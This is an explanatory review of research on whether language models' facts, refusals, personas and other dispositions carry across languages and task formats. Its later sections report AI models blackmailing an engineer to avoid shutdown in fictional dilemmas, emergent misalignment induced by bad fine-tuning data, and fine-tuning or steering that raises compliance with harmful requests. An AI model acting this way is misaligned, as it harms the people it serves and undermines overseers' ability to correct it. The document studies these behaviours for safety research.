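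The model's internal geometry might explain why some facts fail in some languages. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the direction that represents a fact from an English prompt and compared it with the main directions of variation in text in another language. Recall was more reliable when the fact's direction was nearly at right angles to the language's directions. When they were more closely aligned, the fact and the language seemed to interfere with each other. This is a correlation, but the researchers could use it to predict failures without asking the model the questions.

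### Training a model to reach its facts

If many facts are unreached, training a model to use some of its facts in other languages should also improve its answers about other facts. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Before this training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5.3% of the test questions correctly in all 12 languages.

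One of their methods was a form of reinforcement learning. The model answered each question in all 12 languages and earned a point for each right answer, plus a bonus if every answer was right. The method compared several attempts at the same question, so the model learned from a question only when the attempts earned different rewards.

They then tested the model on questions without answer options from Wang and colleagues' set, excluding any that overlapped with the training material. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 57.1% in the trained languages and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten languages left out of the training. The training had not covered these facts, so the model must have become better at producing facts it had already stored. Some of the gain could come from better answering habits, such as keeping to the language of the question, rather than better recall.

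Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers produced a larger gain on PolyFact's own multiple-choice questions, but raised accuracy on the open questions by only 2.8 points in the trained languages and 4.1 points in the others. Von Rad and colleagues think this fine-tuning mainly taught the multiple-choice format.

Further training on translated talks lowered Qwen's accuracy on the open questions by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 points in the others. Training on the same sentences in many languages evidently isn't enough to make a model's facts available in all of them.

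### A barrier of scripts and names

Most of these experiments use small models that answer without reasoning in writing. Bandarkar and colleagues tested five larger reasoning models on ECLeKTic, whose facts come from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia, and MultiLoKo, which asks about local knowledge in 31 languages.

They wanted to know which differences between languages matter once some questions are harder than others and some models read a language better. They therefore fitted an equation of this form to the results:

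chance of a right answer = model + source language + b₁ × reading score + b₂ × same script + b₃ × same family + b₄ × same language

The first two terms allow for differences between the models and between the sets of questions. The reading score is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, on a comprehension test in the language of the question. Each of the last three variables is 1 if the source language and the language of the question match in that respect, and 0 otherwise.

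| | ECLeKTic | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading score 10 points higher | +10.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Same script | +12.1 points | +13.3 points |
| Same language family | Not significant | Not significant |
| Same language | Not significant | Not significant |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that asking about a German fact in German has no clear advantage over asking in Indonesian once the equation accounts for script and reading ability. The language itself may still matter, but two questions in the same language always share a script and a family, so the separate effects are hard to measure. Translators may also have more trouble with obscure names when the script changes, which would make those questions harder.

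Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that the models often failed to recognise names in another script. To test this, they wrote the opening words of the models' reasoning themselves and included the name in its original spelling. On ECLeKTic, including the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched, compared with the same opening words without the name.

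The improvement closed less than half of the gap between scripts. Without the original name, Qwen3-235B correctly answered 26.1% of the questions in a different script and 32.7% of those in the same script. With the name, it correctly answered 28.6% and 32.7%.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues found a larger effect in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025) when they put the original names into the translated questions. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap between source and target languages in Google's Gemini 2.0 models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bandarkar and colleagues measured a gap between scripts in models that could reason about the name before answering.

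In both experiments, the original spelling also restores token overlap, so it would help just as much if the model had only a surface association between a Hindi name and a year. The results therefore show that the spelling of a name can block access to a fact, but they don't show that the model connects the name to a concept.

Models can sometimes handle unfamiliar spellings. Piratla and colleagues found the name Pavagadh, a place in India, on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the model answered a question about it correctly in almost every language they tried. Across the questions they examined, the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web poorly predicted how many languages the model could answer in.

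Bandarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a translator might have changed a name. This brought modest gains, mainly for questions in a different script. On ECLeKTic, for example, Qwen3-30B's overall accuracy rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. The training examples didn't contain the missing facts, so the models must already have had a few of them.

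### Wrong or merely unsure?

A single wrong answer doesn't show which answer the model would give most often. Piratla and colleagues argue that models usually favour the same answer in both languages but are less sure of it in the target language.

Piratla and colleagues use the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation founded in 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year when asked in Hindi, but often a wrong one in Hebrew. If the model could not access the fact from Hebrew, its answers should be guesses unrelated to the Hindi answer, which they call a biased error. If it only lacked confidence, its answers should scatter around 1992, which they call an unbiased error.

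They describe this with a score z for each possible answer and a number α that sets how strongly the model prefers high scores:

P(answer k) = e^(α z_k) / (e^(α z₁) + e^(α z₂) + ...)

In an unbiased error, the scores are the same in both languages but α is lower in the target language, so the probabilities are more even and the most likely answer stays the same. In a biased error, the scores differ between the languages, and a different answer becomes the most likely.

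An invented example shows how repeated questions can separate the two. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 90% of the time in Hindi, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving α then replaces the odds with their square root. If α is half as large in Hebrew and the error is unbiased, the odds there are 3 to 1, so the model is right 75% of the time. If the error is biased, suppose the odds in Hebrew are 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The table shows how often the most common answer is right when the question is asked several times.

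| Number of attempts | Hindi | Hebrew, unbiased error | Hebrew, biased error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 11 | Almost 100% | 97% | 3% |

With an unbiased error, the gap between the languages falls from 15 points to about 3. With a biased error, it grows.

Turning off the randomness in the model's answers, instead of asking repeatedly, can be misleading. Without randomness, Gemini always answered 1986 when asked about Kreeda Bharti, but with the usual amount of randomness, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a typical spread of 8.4 years.

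Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. As they averaged more answers, the results in the source and target languages became more similar. They estimate that the error was unbiased for about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and for 95% of those in a second test, which mixed languages within multiple-choice questions.

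The ECLeKTic figure comes from a fairly loose comparison. The researchers converted answers into vectors that reflect their meaning, and counted two languages as agreeing if their average vectors were about as close as those of correct answers usually are. An average of several different wrong names might pass this test. But they also looked at questions whose answer is a year, which a program can compare exactly. When a model almost always gave the same year in the source language, that year was nearly always its most common answer in the target language too.

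In another test, the prompt also included translations of the question, except any in the source language's script. The table shows the share of cases in which a model answered correctly in both the source and target languages.

| Model | Question alone | Translated into English first | With five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 54.7% | 55.6% |
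| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 27.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 36.2% | 35.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from the five translations, 12 points, but this is poor evidence for the theory. The model did equally well when it translated the question only into English, so it may have had trouble understanding some of the languages. The other four models gained 3.5 to 5.1 points, which fits the theory better because translating into English helped them less or not at all.

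A third possibility, between absent and unreached, is an unbiased error, in which the model reaches the right answer in the target language but only weakly. Piratla and colleagues don't know why the model's confidence falls when the language changes, and their results may not apply to languages that are rare in the training text.

### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Facts can also be hard to reach within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

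A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce it in a context similar to its original one. The researchers give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. To pass, the model must produce the fact in more than half of its attempts on at least one version.

A fact counts as known if the model, without the passage, correctly answers each of four questions about it in more than half of its attempts. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, two questions ask in different words where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

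GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. With written reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Rare facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones in the best models, but the gap in recall between rare and popular facts often exceeded 25 points.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and recalling, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would have encoded 99% of the facts but known only 66%. Results for the same fact are likely to be correlated, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

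Another result doesn't depend on these definitions. The models did worse when a question reversed the order of the original text, unless they could choose from a list of answers. They could recognise "Oasis" as the answer without being able to produce it. Multiple-choice tests such as the Persian one may therefore detect transfer that open questions would miss.

Calderon and colleagues changed the wording and direction of the questions but kept the language the same. If a third of the facts are hard to recall even without a change of language, some failures in other languages are probably also due to difficulty with recall.

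A fact can also count as "encoded" without the model having a concept. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person. These models could recite the texts but rarely answer questions about them, so they would pass the test for encoding with only a surface association. Written reasoning might help a model recall some of these facts by recreating part of the original text, which would supply the missing words.

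### Old facts and newly taught ones

A model has probably read the name of Canada's capital many times in both English and Chinese. When a Chinese question produces "Ottawa" in the middle layers but "Toronto" in the output, the correct answer may come from English text and the error from a habit learned in Chinese. The experiment shows that a Chinese question can reach the fact in a shared form, but not that it could reach a fact the model had learned only in English.

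This limits most of the evidence from inside models, since the facts in Wang and colleagues' and Lu and colleagues' tests are about well-known countries, religions and musicians. The ECLeKTic results come closer to testing facts learned in only one language, but there is no guarantee that the models learned them that way. Gaber and colleagues controlled every exposure to their copies of English, and almost nothing transferred between the copies. It remains unclear whether those facts were absent from the second copy or merely unreached.

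Combining these methods could settle the question for new facts. A researcher could train a model on invented facts in English until it answers reliably, then ask about each one many times in Arabic. If the right answer is the most common one, the fact has transferred, but weakly. If the answers are no better than guesses, the researcher could add a vector like Lu and colleagues' Δ, calculated from other facts so that it can't contain the answer. If the right answer then appears, the fact was already in the model. If it doesn't, the fact may be absent, or the vector may be the wrong one.

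## Do trained dispositions cross languages and formats?

A disposition is a general tendency in a model's behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or keeping up a persona. Dispositions trained in English often appear in other languages, though less strongly in languages with little text online. They also carry over to new kinds of task, but some that are obvious in chat are much weaker when the model works as an agent using software tools.

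### Why a disposition might travel further than a fact

To learn an invented fact, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, a model has to link a particular name to a particular answer. To use the fact in Arabic, it also has to recognise the name there. Learning a disposition may require much less, because the model has already read insults, threats and polite replies in many languages before fine-tuning, and it may represent harmfulness in a form that those languages partly share. Fine-tuning in English could just strengthen or weaken this representation, which would change the model's behaviour in every language that uses it.

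This is a hypothesis, and a simplified calculation makes it more precise. Suppose fine-tuning in English adds the same vector to the model's internal state h on every prompt:

h′ = h + a u_E

Here u_E is a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents the disposition in English, and a is the strength of the change. If another language has its own direction u_L, also of length 1, the state moves along that direction by

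a (u_E · u_L) = a cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The model doesn't have to recognise any name for this to happen. In knowledge editing, by contrast, the effect depends on how the model represents the edited subject in each language.

If the hypothesis is right, dispositions should transfer between languages that share no tokens, and transfer best where the two directions are most alike. A disposition made up of new, arbitrary rules should transfer about as badly as a new fact, because the model has nothing to strengthen.

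### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early success in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one of two texts more likely than the other. Their training set had 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They then had the models continue about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

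| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The researchers also looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using English comments, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active when the model continued toxic prompts. A neuron is a single unit that responds to a pattern in the text and makes certain tokens more likely. One of these neurons promoted words for sex in several languages and more than one alphabet. When the researchers manually turned down all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English preference training had also reduced the activity of these neurons in every language.

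Token overlap can't explain why the model became less abusive in Chinese, since Chinese insults are written with different tokens from English ones. The training must have acted on something the languages share, but that could be quite shallow. If a neuron promotes rude words in many languages, turning it down makes the model politer in all those languages without teaching it why to avoid them. The continuations were only 20 tokens long, so they provide little evidence of a deeper change.

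Transfer was also stronger for languages that mGPT represented more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by checking how often the model's internal state for a sentence was closest to the state for its translation. This score correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. A different script isn't the whole explanation, because Czech uses the Latin alphabet. All four languages also had relatively little text in mGPT's training data.

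### Bad behaviour crosses too

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) induced it in Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, using only English data. The researchers then tested the model in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

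The misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages, but unevenly. The researchers found an apparent shared direction for misalignment inside the model, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but differences in the model's command of each language could also produce it. Tests for emergent misalignment usually count only coherent answers, so a model that writes poor Yoruba may seem better behaved in Yoruba than it is.

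Personality traits can cross as well. *Personality Vector* (2025) derived weight changes from English dialogue and merged them into a Korean and a Chinese model, and both models' personalities moved in the intended direction. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) tested a trained Socratic persona in seven languages. The persona's short replies carried over well, but its habit of asking questions carried over unreliably. The samples were tiny, with only ten prompts in English.

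Reasoning skills are a useful comparison because training may mostly strengthen something the model already has here too. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in one language carries over to others. For two of the Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved Chinese the most, although the languages use different scripts. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker.

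### Refusal is less dependable

Refusing harmful requests might seem to be the same kind of disposition, but the evidence is more mixed. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied it in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. They averaged a model's internal states over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones, which gave a direction r_E. They did the same in each African language to get r_L, and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

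retained share = 100 × (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

A score of 100% would mean that harmful prompts move the model's state as far along the English direction as they do in English. A negative score means that they move it the other way. Native speakers corrected the translations, and these were the scores at layer 16:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
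| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

Even the best score, the retained share, combines two kinds of loss, because it equals the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For Swahili in Llama the cosine was 0.46, so the Swahili direction must have been about 59% as long as the English one. The model therefore separated harmful from safe prompts less clearly in Swahili and along a different direction.

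Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the harmful prompts to suit local culture. Within each language, the directions for the literal and rewritten prompts were almost identical, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But both directions were calculated by subtracting the same set of safe prompts, which makes them more alike regardless of what the model understands. The high cosines therefore don't establish that the model recognises the harm in Hausa however someone phrases it but fails to connect it with the English idea. The measurements also concern internal states, and a model may still refuse a Hausa request through some other mechanism.

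Whether a disposition transfers probably depends a great deal on the languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) summarises earlier work that found nearly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages. Yoo and colleagues themselves studied the assistant persona, the helpful character that a chatbot adopts by default. In each of 31 languages, they compared the internal states of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B when it answered as itself and when it played one of 30 other roles, and took the difference as the direction of the persona.

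Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Languages with more pages on the web tended to be closer to English. Neither a shared alphabet nor a large amount of text guaranteed similarity, since Swahili scored lowest despite using Latin letters and Chinese scored only 0.621. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks.

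By the formula above, a change in the English direction would reach Spanish at 91% of its strength and Swahili at 38%. Yoo and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour in nine languages by adding the persona direction to the model's state, or subtracting it, while a prompt urged the model to play a harmful character. The unchanged model gave clear and useful harmful help 51.1% of the time. The strongest push towards the assistant persona reduced this to 22.9%, and the English direction worked about as well as each language's own. Pushes the other way raised the rate to as much as 57.7%, and for these the English direction was weaker than each language's own by an average of 2.1 percentage points. A partly shared direction can therefore be enough to control behaviour in other languages.

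Other evidence points to partial sharing. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found a small set of neurons involved in refusal in both English and other languages. Suppressing these neurons made models less safe in several languages, and languages that shared more of them with English tended to be safer.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that the language of the training data makes a large difference to refusal. It would make little difference if refusal were a single setting for all languages. They wrote 1,000 harmless English prompts with answers, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. Including repeated runs and variations, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful requests.

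After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training this model in languages other than English generally made it comply less often in English. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after every version of the training, but its compliance in the training language rose for only about half of the languages. These results show that fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often in one language and more often in another. They don't measure how well a trained refusal transfers between languages, because the data was not meant to teach refusal or compliance.

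### From chat to other tasks

A change of format can weaken a disposition even if the language stays the same. In one experiment, researchers took three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that had learned personas in chat, among them sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the model's writing. Its score, the macro-F1, is the average over all personas of

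F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of texts labelled "sarcastic" that came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of that model's texts that the classifier found. The macro-F1 was about 0.86 to 0.95 on chat replies. When the same models worked as agents with tools and had to send an email, it was only 0.29 to 0.55 on the email text, where guessing would give about 0.09.

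Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the tools and asked for a draft of the email, so the email format explains only part of it. This result also makes it less likely that the classifier, which was trained on chat replies, simply couldn't detect personas in emails. The personas may depend partly on prompts that look like chat, which would be a kind of surface association. A model might also leave poetry out of a work email because it would be inappropriate there.

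Larger models and different training may do better. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that, in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, traits trained in chat held up in situations far from the training data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training did not cover.

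Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied which changes of format matter in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They arranged harmful training data in a grid of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They then fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one cell, such as medical advice, and tested it on all twelve cells.

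Misbehaviour spread more evenly across domains than across tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write a misleading summary about medicine. If the model had tied its misbehaviour to the vocabulary of the subject, one would expect the reverse, because medical advice shares far more specialist words with medical summaries than with financial advice. The model could still have linked bad answers to the way people ask for advice, though, since tasks have their own recurring phrases. Some tasks also leave less room for harm. It is hard to write a coherent but dangerous summary of a mathematics passage.

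To reduce the role of fixed wording, Askin and colleagues ran an artificial version of the experiment. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of "steps", each standing for an idea and written in randomly varied tokens. The task again mattered more than the domain. Misbehaviour also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well, which fits the idea that training works best on abilities the model already has. In the natural-language experiments, good examples from almost any cell brought misbehaviour close to zero in the others, as if the model were returning to an earlier way of behaving.

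### Teaching principles instead of answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, provides some of the strongest evidence against word matching. Its tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Training on about 30 million tokens of closely similar dilemmas with well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens it reached 1%. But training on closely similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which covered other situations.

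The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The model only talks in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down. On the original test, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in the audits. If the model had learned only a surface association, the near-copies should have worked better, because they shared much more wording with the test. The quality of the advice also mattered, since misbehaviour was about 1% with a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and 19% without it.

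Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less often, so they had probably learned more than how to recite it.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. Part of the good behaviour seems tied to the character called Claude, so a test in another language would have to keep or replace that name deliberately.

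### New rules behave more like new facts

The results for Claude concern honesty, restraint and other ideas that are common in every model's training data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied something much less familiar, a charter they invented for assigning ships' crews to trading runs. One of its rules gives a run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price gave the same result.

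When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had shaped its motivation. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, documents about maximising profit led to profitable choices 92% of the time, and replacing 2% of the examples with contrary ones reduced this only to 46%. The profit motive was already familiar to the model and was harder to remove, as the hypothesis would predict, but most of these figures come from a single training run.

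Descriptions also helped less with rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. The charter documents raised GLM's use of two such rules from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, from 26% to 37%. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of them. After the contrary examples had changed its decisions, GLM could still explain the charter and said it preferred rules to profit. Baines and colleagues thus found that a model can recall a description without acting on it, as in the chatbot experiments with Pangolin.

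### Behaving well without understanding the statement

Transfer across languages is weaker evidence that a model learned a concept when a disposition transfers than when a specific fact does. For example, a model trained on English documents that say an assistant is honest about its mistakes might become more honest in Korean. The model may have understood what the documents said about mistakes, or their approving tone alone may have strengthened a general tendency to behave well that already existed in both languages.

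In an invented example, a model that understood the documents behaves well in the Korean test 90% of the time, and a model with only the general tendency does so 80% of the time. If both explanations are equally likely at first, good behaviour raises the probability of understanding to just 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Now suppose the test asks for a birth year with 20 possible values. A model that learned the year answers correctly 90% of the time, and one that never learned it does so only 5% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that the fact transferred to Korean to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%.

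*Social Priors* (2026) examines whether documents about people treating one another badly make a model less cooperative. Such documents are also gloomy, so to separate content from tone, the researchers wrote control documents about good and bad luck in which nobody treats anyone well or badly. However, variants of the sentence "there was no one to blame" occurred in 64% of the misfortune documents and 14% of the fortune documents, so a model could learn the repeated phrase instead of the intended difference. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) guards against this problem by using documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals but never say outright that one should care about animals, so that the model has no slogan to copy.

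### Statements in one language, behaviour in another

No published study appears to have trained a disposition purely through statements in one language and tested it in another. Li and colleagues' preference training and the Tiny Aya experiment tested transfer across languages, but both used examples of good or bad text. The experiments with charters and constitutions used descriptions, but they varied the situation and kept the language the same.

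The closest experiment on statements is probably *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank but did not disappear after the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

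OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the models to reason, and there was no clear improvement in more realistic chat and agent tests. In most of the follow-up tests, documents about badly behaved AI helped as much as documents about well-behaved AI, which is hard to explain if the models were just imitating what they had read. Both kinds of document may have made the idea of alignment more prominent, and later training may then have determined how the models behaved.

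A better test would use statements that differ in content but not in vocabulary or tone. A researcher could write one set of English documents saying that an assistant puts loyalty above candour when the two conflict, and another saying the reverse. Neither set would include an example of the assistant making such a choice. After training one model on each set, the researcher would give both models the same conflict in Korean. If each model chose as its own documents described, neither shared tokens nor a general tendency to behave well could explain the difference. The results for the crew charter suggest that descriptions alone may have little effect even in English, so the researcher would first have to test both models on the same conflict in newly worded English.
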